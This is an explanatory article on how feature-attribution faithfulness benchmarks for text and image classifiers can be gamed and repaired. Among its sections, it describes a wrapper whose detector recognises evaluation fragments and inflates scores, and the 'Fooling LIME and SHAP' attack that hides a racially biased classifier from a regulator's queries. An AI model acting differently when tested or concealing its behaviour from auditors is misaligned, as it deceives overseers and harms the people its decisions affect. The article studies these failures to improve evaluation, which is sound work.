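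Huang and Chan ran the original tests on film reviews from the IMDb dataset with Llama, an open language model. Random attributions, the control, beat four gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, by keeping about four times as much text. The random attributions kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132 on Soft-NS, while the gradient-based methods kept 18 to 21 words and scored between 0.086 and 0.089.

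Their correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average becomes a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

For example, suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The first keeps 30% of the words on average and the second keeps 60%. If the target is 30%, the first method's scores need no change, and raising the second's to a power of about 2.7 gives 0.75, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. The order of the words stays the same, and both methods now keep 30% of them on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and report the area under the curve.

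The correction worked well for sufficiency. On the IMDb reviews, random attributions dropped to last place on both language models that Huang and Chan tested. It worked much less well for comprehensiveness. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, random attributions beat every real method on one model and came second on the other, behind Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM.

Huang and Chan point out that controlling the amount of text also leaves the masked inputs as strange as before. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, every method averaged above 1.5 on the corrected Soft-NC for one of the models, where 1 is the effect of blanking the entire text. On average, removing part of the text changed that model's output more than removing all of it, which makes the score hard to interpret as a measure of how much information the removed words carried.

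### Searching for the best explanation

Even when evaluators prevent methods from gaining an advantage by keeping more of the input, a developer can still search for the features that give the best score. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, asked why nobody did this routinely. If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, the obvious method is to search for the explanation that maximises them. LIME and SHAP instead define importance in other ways, and their explanations are scored on these metrics only afterwards.

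The search is possible because computing a removal score requires only the model, the input and the explanation, and a developer has all three. An accuracy test, by contrast, compares the model's predictions with labels that the model is not given.

Zhou and Shah maximised the sum of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, averaged over every number of removed or retained words. A sentence of 19 words, the average in their data, has about $10^{17}$ possible rankings, so they used a shortcut called beam search. It tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 best candidates, tries every remaining word in second place after each, and continues until it has ranked the whole sentence. The search can compare incomplete rankings because the score is a sum over steps.

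Beam search scored 0.720 on film reviews when explaining a RoBERTa language model fine-tuned to rate sentiment. LIME, the best existing method, scored 0.649, and a random ranking scored 0.006. The search took 4.37 seconds per explanation, slightly less than LIME. Even a version that kept only one candidate at each step scored 0.697, and it took 0.38 seconds.

Zhou and Shah knew that Goodhart's law might apply, so they looked for signs of it, first by testing beam search on other scores. Beam search needed to remove the smallest share of words before the classifier changed its decision, 25.2% against LIME's 28.1%, but it did worse than LIME on a score that correlates each word's rank with the effect of removing that word alone. These checks are weak because they also remove words from the input and run the same model.

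Zhou and Shah then added random noise to the rankings. If the search had relied on a word that mattered only in one unusual fragment, swapping a few ranks should have removed its advantage. The search's comprehensiveness score fell slightly faster than those of other methods but remained the highest, even after many swaps. They concluded that the search overfitted the model only slightly, if at all.

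Their most informative check used reviews with a planted answer. They gave the reviews random labels, so that the original text was useless, and then added a word or a sentence that matched the label, or replaced common words such as "a" and "the" according to a code. A classifier trained on this data can do well only by using the planted text. The table compares the original removal scores with precision, the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top:

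| Method | Comprehensiveness plus sufficiency | Precision, word added | Precision, sentence added | Precision, words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Plain gradient | 0.218 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.006 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Beam search clearly finds real evidence, so its high score is not meaningless. But its lead over LIME disappears, and the plain gradient, which did far worse on the removal scores, is slightly better at finding an added sentence. Beam search came first when only one class received an added sentence, with a precision of 0.92 against LIME's 0.84. Zhou and Shah explain that this case resembles what the removal scores measure, because deleting the sentence recreates a typical review of the other class. When both classes have added sentences,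 deleting one does not recreate a typical review of either class.

### Optimising on a model that knows masked inputs

Hase and colleagues also recommend searching for the best score, but only after changing how the model is trained. The model's output on masked text depends partly on its random starting weights, so an optimiser may be maximising something the model never learned from data.

They compared several search methods with LIME, integrated gradients and others on six text datasets, generally allowing each method 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. Their own method, Parallel Local Search, starts from ten random selections of words, makes small changes to each and keeps a change if the score improves. It was the only method that consistently beat random search, which tries random selections and returns the best-scoring one. Random search does not estimate how important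 each word is, yet on sufficiency it beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 percentage points.

Their remedy, counterfactual training, gives the model a second copy of each training text with the same label and 50 to 95% of the words masked at random. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on masked texts improved by up to 22.9 points. The masking technique also made little difference after this training. Before it, BERT's accuracy on SST-2 could differ by more than ten points depending on whether the tester replaced words with a placeholder or with zeros.

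Optimised scores were often much lower on the retrained models. On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness of Parallel Local Search fell from 72.8 points on the standard model to 47.8 on the retrained one. On SNLI, where the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, the method's sufficiency fell from 1.7 to −14.2. The positive score means that the standard model was slightly more confident on the selected fragments than on the complete sentences. Hase and colleagues take these drops as evidence that the scores are easier to optimise on inputs unfamiliar to the model, because it is easier to find a fragment that pushes its confidence to 0 or 1.

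Comprehensiveness may have fallen partly because counterfactual training teaches a model to give the right label when most of the words are missing, so its confidence should drop less when words are deleted. This explanation fits the SNLI result less well, because the same training should have raised sufficiency. Counterfactual training also produces a new model. Its explanations are useful if that model is the one deployed, but they don't explain the standard model it replaced.

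### Methods designed around the benchmark

Image attribution methods increasingly rely on measures similar to those used to evaluate them. Score-CAM weights channels by the model's response to masked images and then reports Average Drop, which measures nearly the same thing. Opti-CAM adjusts the weights for each image to maximise the masked image's class score. *Less is More* (2025) selects a small set of image regions and reports deletion, insertion and the highest confidence that any selection reached.

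*Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce the maps, using a smooth approximation of deletion and insertion as the training objective. It presents this as an advantage because the method needs no assumptions about how the model behaves. Learned methods can also encode the prediction in their choice of features, which is a separate problem. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) reports insertion and deletion together with the number of model runs a search needs, in thousands. This at least lets readers see when a method gets its score from a larger search.

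Taking pixels out of a photograph or putting them in can accidentally create an adversarial pattern, a change that means nothing to a person but pushes a network strongly towards some class. Some researchers still think insertion is a safer score than deletion. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) treats insertion as its main score, on the grounds that the adversarial characteristics of neural networks can make deletion misleading.

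### Pathway rerouting

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimised insertion directly to see what kind of map would win. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), makes five masks that keep 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the image. Each pixel $p$ of a mask has a value $\alpha_p$ between 0 and 1 (original image $x$). For a mask that should keep a share $s$ of $n$ pixels, EQO uses gradients to maximise

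$$f_c\big(\alpha\odot x+(1-\alpha)\odot r\big)-\beta\,\Big|\sum_p\alpha_p-s\,n\Big|$$

where $f_c$ is the network's raw score for the class and the second term penalises a mask of the wrong size. Each mask must contain the next smaller one, and the average of all five is the saliency map.

On 3,000 ImageNet images, EQO had an insertion score of 0.729 on VGG-16, compared with 0.487 for the best existing method. On ResNet-50, the scores were 0.849 and 0.566. But EQO's maps were scattered fragments, and its deletion scores were a warning sign, as they were the worst of any method on both networks.

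A control experiment suggests that EQO's insertion score was high because its masks acted as adversarial patterns. Zhang and McMillan ran the optimiser on a completely black image with a chosen target class. The image contained no objects, so any evidence for the class had to come from the masking. EQO still produced the chosen class for between 92.8% and 100% of targets on six networks.

The maps for real photographs could still have been using the right evidence, so Zhang and McMillan also looked inside the networks. They took the intact photograph and switched off channels in a late layer one at a time, always choosing the channel whose loss hurt the predicted class most, until the network's confidence had halved. The channels they had switched off were the ones that supported the original prediction. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off. The ratio

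$$\rho=\frac{\text{insertion score with the supporting channels off}}{\text{insertion score with the network intact}}$$

shows how much of a map's score survives. If the highlighted pixels raise confidence through the same channels as the full photograph, much of the score should disappear.

For the existing methods in the comparison, $\rho$ was between 0.36 and 0.46, while for EQO it was 0.79 on VGG-16 and 0.82 on ResNet-50. Switching off the same number of random channels left about 99.5% of the score for every method, so the supporting channels did matter more than random ones. With EQO's partial images, the networks had produced the same answer mostly through other channels, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting.

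They then tried to prevent it. Their ClipGrad rule compares the network's internal values on the masked image with those on the original photograph. Whenever a step of the optimiser would push a value further from the original, the rule blocks that part of the step. The results for VGG-16 include three versions of the rule:

| Method | Insertion | $\rho$ | Black images that produced the requested class |
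|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 0.486 | 0.361 | not tested |
| EQO without ClipGrad | 0.729 | 0.793 | 94.7% |
| EQO, no value may move away | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.1% |
| EQO, inactive units may not switch on | 0.566 | 0.423 | 0.1% |
| EQO, a one-sided limit on values | 0.557 | 0.424 | 95.2% |

Under the strictest rule, EQO lost about nine tenths of its lead over the best existing method on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Most of the lead therefore depended on internal behaviour that the original photograph did not produce. The small lead that remained suggests that some optimisation of insertion is harmless.

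One internal check isn't enough, because the version in the last row has a $\rho$ close to the normal range but can still produce almost any class from a black image. Comparing internal values directly isn't enough either. Zhang and McMillan report that EQO's values on VGG-16 were much further from the originals than those of other methods. That is true by squared distance, but by cosine similarity, which compares the relative pattern of the values and ignores their overall size, integrated gradients was further from the originals than EQO. Integrated gradients had an insertion score of only 0.098, so its partial images probably looked unfamiliar because the network could not recognise them, not because they were adversarial.

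The evidence is also weaker for transformers. On DeiT-Small, an image transformer, Zhang and McMillan masked image patches instead of channels, and EQO's ratio of 0.453 was slightly lower than that of two established methods. The black-image test did separate EQO from the version constrained with ClipGrad, at 99.5% of targets versus 0.1%. Zhang and McMillan accept that $\rho$ has no threshold above which a map counts as unfaithful, and that switching channels off may put the network in an unnatural state.

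### Whether to optimise the score

Zhou and Shah's case for optimisation is strong if one accepts the score. The explanation that maximises the score is then the best one by definition, and the other methods are indirect ways of getting a worse one. Zhou and Shah also point out that any method can be turned into a benchmark. For instance, if a tester graded explanations by their distance from LIME's, LIME would always win. Winning is therefore evidence for a method only to the extent that there are independent reasons to trust the score.

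Zhang and McMillan's results are consistent with the finding that beam search behaved well, because the two optimisers had very different amounts of freedom. Beam search could only reorder about 19 real words, whereas EQO could use the network's gradients to set every pixel in five masks, which is roughly 250,000 values for an image of the usual 224 by 224 pixels. A space of that size has far more room for adversarial patterns. The risk for a word-based search is probably higher on long documents than on one-sentence reviews, but Zhou and Shah tested only the reviews.

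Optimising a removal score therefore seems reasonable when the search is narrow and the model has trained on masked inputs, as Hase and colleagues recommend. It is much riskier with free-form masks on a standard image network. In either case, a developer who has optimised a score cannot also use it as evidence that the method is faithful. That evidence has to come from a test that the search did not use, such as planted answers or the black-image test, and those tests stop being independent once developers optimise for them too. Zhou and Shah would judge explanations by whether they make a measurable difference to a practical task, such as finding a spurious correlation or auditing a model for fairness.

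## A model that recognises when it is being tested

A developer can also change the model without changing the explanations. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper does this for text classifiers. It works because a program can easily tell a whole review from one with words missing.

### How the wrapper works

The wrapper combines the original classifier with a detector, a second model that sorts inputs into whole texts, highlighted words on their own, and texts without their highlighted words. If the input is one of these two kinds of fragment, the detector also predicts which label the classifier gave the whole text. This gives five possible cases with two labels, and $2|\mathcal{Y}|+1$ with $|\mathcal{Y}|$ labels. Hsia and colleagues trained the detector on every text in the training set together with both of its fragments.

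The wrapper sends whole texts to the original classifier and returns its output unchanged. If the detector identifies an input as only the highlighted words from a review that the classifier rated positive, the wrapper outputs 100% confidence in "positive". If it identifies the input as the same review without those words, the wrapper outputs 0% for "positive" and 100% for another label.

No other answers could score better. Let $c$ be the classifier's confidence on the whole text. Confidence on a fragment must lie between 0 and 1, so sufficiency is at most $1-c$ and comprehensiveness is at most $c$, and their sum is at most 1. Suppose $c=0.9$, and the classifier without the wrapper has a confidence of 0.8 on the highlighted words and 0.7 on the rest. Its sufficiency is −0.1 and its comprehensiveness is 0.2, a total of 0.1. With a perfect detector, the wrapper scores 0.1 on sufficiency and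 0.9 on comprehensiveness, a total of 1. This maximum is the same for every value of $c$, so the developer need not change the model's confidence on whole texts.

### Results on ERASER

Hsia and colleagues used BERT for both the classifiers and the detectors and tested them on five ERASER datasets. Each explanation was the top-scoring 10% of a text's tokens (words or parts of words). The explanations came from LIME, integrated gradients, the model's attention weights and a random ranking, and each combination of classifier and method got its own detector. These are the results for Movies, a set of film reviews:

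| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 92.4 both with and without the wrapper. But random highlights with the wrapper scored far higher on comprehensiveness than LIME did without it.

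Comprehensiveness had more room to improve than sufficiency because the original classifier was still 77.7% confident on average without the highlighted words, and already 85.8% confident on those words alone. The remaining negative sufficiency scores must come from detector errors, since a perfect detector would never give a score below 0. The Movies detectors were right for 85.0% to 93.7% of inputs.

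The paper gives identical scores for random highlights on Movies and BoolQ, both before and after wrapping, so one set may be a copying error. But the finding doesn't depend on these scores. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, wrapped random highlights had a comprehensiveness of 0.75, while the best unwrapped method had 0.31.

More accurate detectors generally gave better scores. For LIME on BoolQ, the detector was right 99.8% of the time, and the total of the two scores rose from 0.16 to the maximum of 1.00. On Evidence Inference, which uses reports of clinical trials, detector accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 88.9%, and the totals for the wrapped model were between 0.50 and 0.79. A detector that mistakes a whole text for a fragment can also change a real prediction, but the effect on F1 was small. The largest falls were from 71.4 to 70.3 on MultiRC and from 90.7 to 89.2 on FEVER,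 a fact-checking dataset.

The explanations stay the same because the wrapper returns those computed for the original classifier. Running LIME on the wrapped model itself might give a different explanation, because LIME works by hiding words and the detector would receive the resulting fragments.

### Hiding a discriminatory feature

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, had already used a detector to make the explanation itself false. They imagined a company that wants to deploy a biased classifier, and a regulator who can query it but cannot look inside. If $f$ is the biased classifier and $\psi$ is a harmless one, the company deploys

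$$h(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

LIME and SHAP query the classifier mainly on altered rows of data, which usually look unlike real ones. Their explanations therefore describe $\psi$, even though decisions about real people come from $f$.

One test used COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. The biased classifier predicted high risk for every African-American defendant and low risk for everyone else. The harmless classifier used a made-up column unrelated to race. The attack shifted LIME's importance scores from race to the made-up column for every defendant in the test set. In one example, the weight for race went from −0.42 to 0. For SHAP, the attack worked on 84% of defendants. On data about crime in US communities, it worked 100% of the time for both methods. On German credit applications,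 where the hidden feature was gender, it worked 91% of the time for LIME and 85% for SHAP.

The versions built to fool LIME agreed with the biased classifier on every real test row. Those built to fool SHAP agreed on only 75% to 91% of rows, so they hid the bias partly by applying it less consistently. SHAP was also harder to fool when the harmless classifier combined two made-up columns, and the success rate on COMPAS fell to 67%. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's rule that the scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and an average prediction, which tends to spread importance over several features. Researchers are still working on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025).

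The two attacks deceive different people. In the COMPAS case, the regulator gets a false explanation and may approve a racist classifier. The ERASER wrapper leaves the quality of the explanation unchanged but misleads people who rely on the score to choose a method or model. Hsia and colleagues call this manipulating the leaderboard. A removal test would probably not expose the COMPAS attack, because it too queries the classifier on altered rows, where the harmless column does decide the output.

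### Is the score true of the wrapped model?

One could defend the inflated score as a correct measurement of an unusual model. The wrapped classifier is a model in its own right, and its confidence does drop sharply when the highlighted words are missing.

The score describes how the wrapped model treats fragments, but faithfulness concerns what the model relied on for the whole text. That answer came from the original classifier, which works exactly as it did before. The collapse also gives almost no information about which words mattered. If a detector recognised every possible fragment perfectly, any list of words, even a random one, would get the maximum scores of $c$ and $1-c$. The tester has learned that the model reacts to missing text, which gives no reason to prefer one list over another.

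The defence would be stronger for a model that often receives incomplete inputs in use, such as medical records with missing entries, because an explanation should also cover its behaviour on those inputs. Even then, a high score for random highlights would show that the test cannot rank explanations of that model.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) formally defines a similar failure for the explanations that language models write of their own answers. A test is "α-gameable" if a model can score α even when the input changes its explanations mention have no statistical link to the changes that affect its answers. The paper proves that one existing test is 1-gameable. The test counts how often an explanation mentions a change that mattered, so a model that mentions every change gets a perfect score.

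### Comparing methods and comparing models

The wrapper needs control of the model, so a benchmark can block it by requiring every method to explain the same chosen model. Whoever supplies that model should have no stake in the result. Hsia and colleagues did not test this possibility, but they trained a separate detector for each method, so a supplier could conceivably train one that recognises only the fragments a favoured method produces.

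Comparisons between different models are much less reliable, even if nobody is cheating. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) give the example of two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1. The first model's weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second's are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both models output 1, and each model's weights are a perfectly faithful explanation of it. If a tester removes the inputs one at a time, starting with the most important, the first model's output falls by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's average is 0.90. The second explanation gets a better comprehensiveness score only because its model depends on fewer inputs.

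The maximum score also depends on how a model combines its inputs. It is lower for a model that needs only one of two words, like the one that responds to "superb" or "moving", than for a model that needs both. On the same set of short reviews, Edin and colleagues found that the best achievable score averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. They also found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared such scores across models.

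Their repair is to search for the rankings with the lowest and highest possible scores for each model and text, and rescale:

$$\text{Normalised score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{lowest}}{\text{highest}-\text{lowest}}$$

For any one text and model, this leaves the order of the methods unchanged. It would also make a wrapper that reacts to every fragment easy to spot, because the lowest and highest scores would be almost equal. However, it would not stop a wrapper that reacts only to one method's fragments, because that method's ranking would probably get the highest score, which normalises to about 1.

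Some researchers openly train models to raise these scores. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, added comprehensiveness and sufficiency to a classifier's training objective and described the result as more faithful. On the SST film reviews, integrated gradients had a comprehensiveness of 0.119 on an ordinary classifier and 0.292 on one trained this way. But random highlights scored 0.171 on a classifier trained with them, and words that human annotators had not marked as evidence scored 0.242 on a classifier trained with those. Both beat integrated gradients on the ordinary classifier, at about the same accuracy of 93 to 94%. This is a milder form of the pattern that the wrapper produces, with no intent to deceive. Sufficiency did not show the same pattern, with scores of −0.327 for random highlights and −0.258 for integrated gradients on the ordinary classifier.

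Yoshikawa and Iwata (2023), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, fine-tuned image classifiers so that LIME and Grad-CAM maps would get better insertion and deletion scores. In one test with Grad-CAM, both scores improved for 57.8% of images, compared with 34.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. They argue that the method did not overfit the two scores, because it also improved a third score that they had not optimised. That score measures how closely the attributions of randomly removed regions match the fall in the model's confidence. But it is also computed on masked images, so it would also reward a model that had merely learned to react to masks in a way that improves the scores.

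A more favourable reading of both papers is that training made the models rely on fewer features, which really would make them easier to explain. But removal scores alone cannot show whether that happened.

### Training the model on masked inputs

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets so that masked text would be familiar to the model. They left half the texts in each training batch whole and masked a random share of the tokens, between 0 and 100%, in each of the others. This is similar to the counterfactual training of Hase and colleagues, but with a wider range of masking rates.

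Performance on whole texts did not fall, though training took roughly twice as long. On fully masked texts, an ordinary fine-tuned model did much worse than a rule that always picks the most common label. The new models matched that rule, which is about the best anyone can do with no words to read. Madsen and colleagues also ran a statistical test comparing a model's internal values on masked texts with those on validation data, and only the new models consistently passed. Passing doesn't prove that the inputs are familiar, but earlier researchers had not checked this at all.

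They then masked the highest-ranked tokens, recalculated the ranking on what was left, and repeated this until nothing remained. The score is the area between the performance curve for random masking and the curve for the method, so a random ranking gets 0 by definition. These are some results for SST-2 and for bAbI-2, a set of artificial question-answering tasks:

| Method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
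| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| Leaving out one token at a time | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Plain gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input | −3.7 | 19.7 |

Methods that hide tokens generally scored higher, as Madsen and colleagues expected, because these methods benefit when the model handles masks properly. Beam search also optimises the score directly. The plain gradient is at a disadvantage in this table because it cannot separate tokens that support the prediction from tokens that count against it. The other four methods can, so they may push the model towards the wrong label and score better than they would by only removing information.

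Madsen and colleagues also believe that masked training makes the explanations themselves more faithful, but their evidence is indirect. They did not score explanations of ordinarily trained models for comparison, because they consider the test invalid for those models.

As with counterfactual training, the scores apply only to the retrained model. Madsen and colleagues accept this and insist that people should deploy the same model they measure. That rule doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a system already in use.

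Masked training also protects only against accidental failures. It teaches a model to give sensible answers on fragments, but a dishonest developer could still put a detector in front of that model, since text full of mask tokens is as easy to recognise as before. The statistical test would not necessarily catch this, because the inner model would still pass it. To rule out such a wrapper, the tester would have to train the model or inspect the whole system.

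*F-Fidelity* (2024) adds a safeguard to masked training. It removes features at random during the test and never removes more than were masked during fine-tuning.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, avoid retraining altogether. They describe a classifier that found a tumour in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of the image, although the tumour was still visible. Their method, MCal, leaves the classifier as it is and adds a linear correction to its output scores $z$:

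$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

MCal fits $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected output for a masked input matches the classifier's own prediction for the full input. The MCal paper recommends a separate correction for each masking rate. Across eight medical datasets, MCal often reduced the bias from masking more than retraining did, and it did not lower accuracy.

This correction has a similar structure to the ERASER wrapper, since both add a component that changes the output according to how much of the input is missing. Its purpose is different, and a linear correction is far less flexible than a detector that can output any confidence. But Sridhar and colleagues also report that LIME and SHAP explanations score better on sufficiency after the correction, and they take this as a sign that the explanations are better. Sufficiency rewards a model for keeping its original prediction when given only part of the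 input, which is what they fitted the correction to do. Some of the improvement would therefore be likely even if LIME and SHAP ranked the features no better than before.

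## Removing pixels and retraining the model

Madsen and colleagues trained one model to handle masked text and then tested every explanation on it. ROAR ("remove and retrain"), an older and better-known image benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, trains new models for each attribution method. It greys out the pixels the method ranked highest and trains the models on the altered photographs. Grey patches should therefore not be unfamiliar to these models, so any drop in accuracy should reflect missing information.

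Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a uniform colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs classified 0.5% of the altered ones correctly. Accuracy was 63.5% for networks trained on altered photographs, compared with 76.7% for ordinary networks on ordinary photographs. Most of the drop in accuracy without retraining therefore occurred because the altered images were unlike the ones the network was trained on.

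### How ROAR works

The tester trains a network, computes a saliency map for every training and test image, and replaces the top-ranked share of pixels in each image with an average colour. The tester then trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy is better because it suggests that the method found pixels a new network needs.

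Hooker and colleagues removed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels from three collections: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). They trained five networks for each setting and included two controls, a random ranking and an edge detector. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, after removing 90% of the pixels:

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
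| No pixels removed | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Plain gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad on integrated gradients | 69.8 | 64.5 | 82.9 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on the gradient | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad on the gradient | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 |

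The three basic methods did worse than both controls. Hooker and colleagues wrote that these methods did worse than the random ranking at every removal level, but guided backpropagation did slightly better than it at 10% on all three collections. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from 15 noisy copies of each image, did not help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the 15 maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than anything else. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image.

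A variant of the test, "keep and retrain", gives some reason to blame the benchmark rather than the methods for these results. It keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest, so higher accuracy is better. On Birdsnap, networks that saw only the top tenth of pixels according to SmoothGrad on integrated gradients reached 65.4%, almost as high as with whole photographs. A random tenth gave 37.2%. The same map was among the worst in ROAR because its *bottom* tenth was nearly as informative, at 64.5%. This result is strange, but a map with no information would not produce it.

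### The retrained model is a different model

ROAR measures the accuracy of new models trained after the method has produced its explanations. Suppose each input has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and both always equal the label, which is 0 or 1. The model is $f(x)=x_1$, so a correct attribution gives all the credit to $x_1$. ROAR replaces $x_1$ with its average, 0.5, and trains a new model, which learns to use $x_2$ and is right every time. Accuracy has not fallen, so the correct attribution gets the worst possible score. An attribution that credits only $x_2$ gets the same score, because the new model then learns to use $x_1$.

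A removal test without retraining would separate the two attributions, because the original model outputs 0.5 for every input once $x_1$ is removed, while removing $x_2$ doesn't change its output.

ROAR can also score a wrong attribution above a correct one. If $x_1$ matches the label only 90% of the time, a retrained model is 100% accurate without $x_1$ and 90% accurate without $x_2$. Lower accuracy after removal counts as a better score, so the attribution to $x_2$ scores higher even though the original model ignores $x_2$. Zhou and colleagues object more generally that a different feature may support the same accuracy, in which case a correct attribution scores poorly after retraining. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, rather than those of a particular model.

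Hooker and colleagues acknowledged both problems. They argued that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. They also expected redundancy to show up as a sudden drop in accuracy once the last interchangeable feature is removed, so they tested several removal levels. On artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16, ROAR correctly showed no loss of accuracy for the worst possible ranking until 75% of the features were gone. In the two-feature example, however, accuracy drops only when both features are gone, and by then every ranking has the same score.

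In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) proposed Recursive ROAR, a repair for text. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model may rely on "great", but if a tester masks that word, a retrained model can use "liked" instead. Recursive ROAR masks a tenth of the words, retrains, computes a new ranking for the new model, and masks another tenth. A faithful method should find "liked" in the next round. On the artificial data from the original ROAR paper, with a linear model's weights as the explanation, the recursive version matched the ideal curve and ordinary ROAR did not. On a dataset of long medical records, the plain gradient beat random masking only in the recursive version.

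Recomputing the explanation after each retraining solves much of the redundancy problem but moves the test even further from the original model. Only the first tenth of the masked words is chosen using an explanation of that model, and each later tenth is chosen using an explanation of a newly retrained one. The result therefore measures the attribution method in general more than any explanation a user has seen. Even among methods there was no clear winner, because the ranking changed with the dataset and the type of model.

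### The outline of the missing pixels

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, noted that a retrained model can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out how much these extra cues matter.

One example is a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, and ROAR paints over it in grey. The grey patch is on the same side as the object was, so a new network can learn to classify the images from the patch's position. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

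Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (the record of which pixels are missing) and $\tilde x$ the altered image. Mutual information, written $I$, measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Rong and colleagues use it as a stand-in for the accuracy a new network can reach. With two equally common classes, 0 bits allows 50% accuracy, 1 bit allows 100%, and half a bit allows somewhere between 75 and 89%. They split the information in the altered image into three terms:

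$$I(\tilde x;C)=I(\tilde x;C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid \tilde x)$$

The first term is the information the altered image gives about the class when the mask is already known, which is what the benchmark is supposed to measure. The second is the information the mask gives by itself. The third is the information the mask would still add once the altered image is known, and it offsets the second if the mask can't be inferred from the altered image.

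In the left-or-right example, the mask reveals the class, so the second term is 1 bit. Nothing else in the image helps, so the first term is 0. A grey patch makes the mask visible, so the third term is also 0, and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the tester could fill the hole so well that nobody could find it, the second term would still be 1 bit, but the third would also be 1 bit. The total would then be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the new network would have to guess, as it should.

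To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained networks on masks alone, with no pixel values. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and eight attribution methods based on integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Networks trained on the masks from SmoothGrad on integrated gradients reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full photographs. A second small network identified the missing pixels in altered photographs with almost no errors, so filling them with the average colour did not hide the mask.

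A good explanation can produce a mask that reveals the class, because the outline of a horse should differ from that of a lorry. Under ROAR, this leak lowers the score because the retrained model can recognise the outline. In keep and retrain, the same leak raises the score. Rong and colleagues point out that a map that removes pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other would get a perfect score in keep and retrain while explaining nothing. The leak could also account for the odd Birdsnap result, since the outline of the kept region can identify a bird whether the tester keeps the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels.

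### ROAD

Rong and colleagues' replacement, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills the holes less conspicuously. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal neighbour. Some neighbours may be missing too, so the tester solves the equations for all missing pixels together. The tester then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise filled pixels by their exact averages. A generative network gave more natural results, but it took a lot of computation to train and sometimes added new features, such as markings on a dog.

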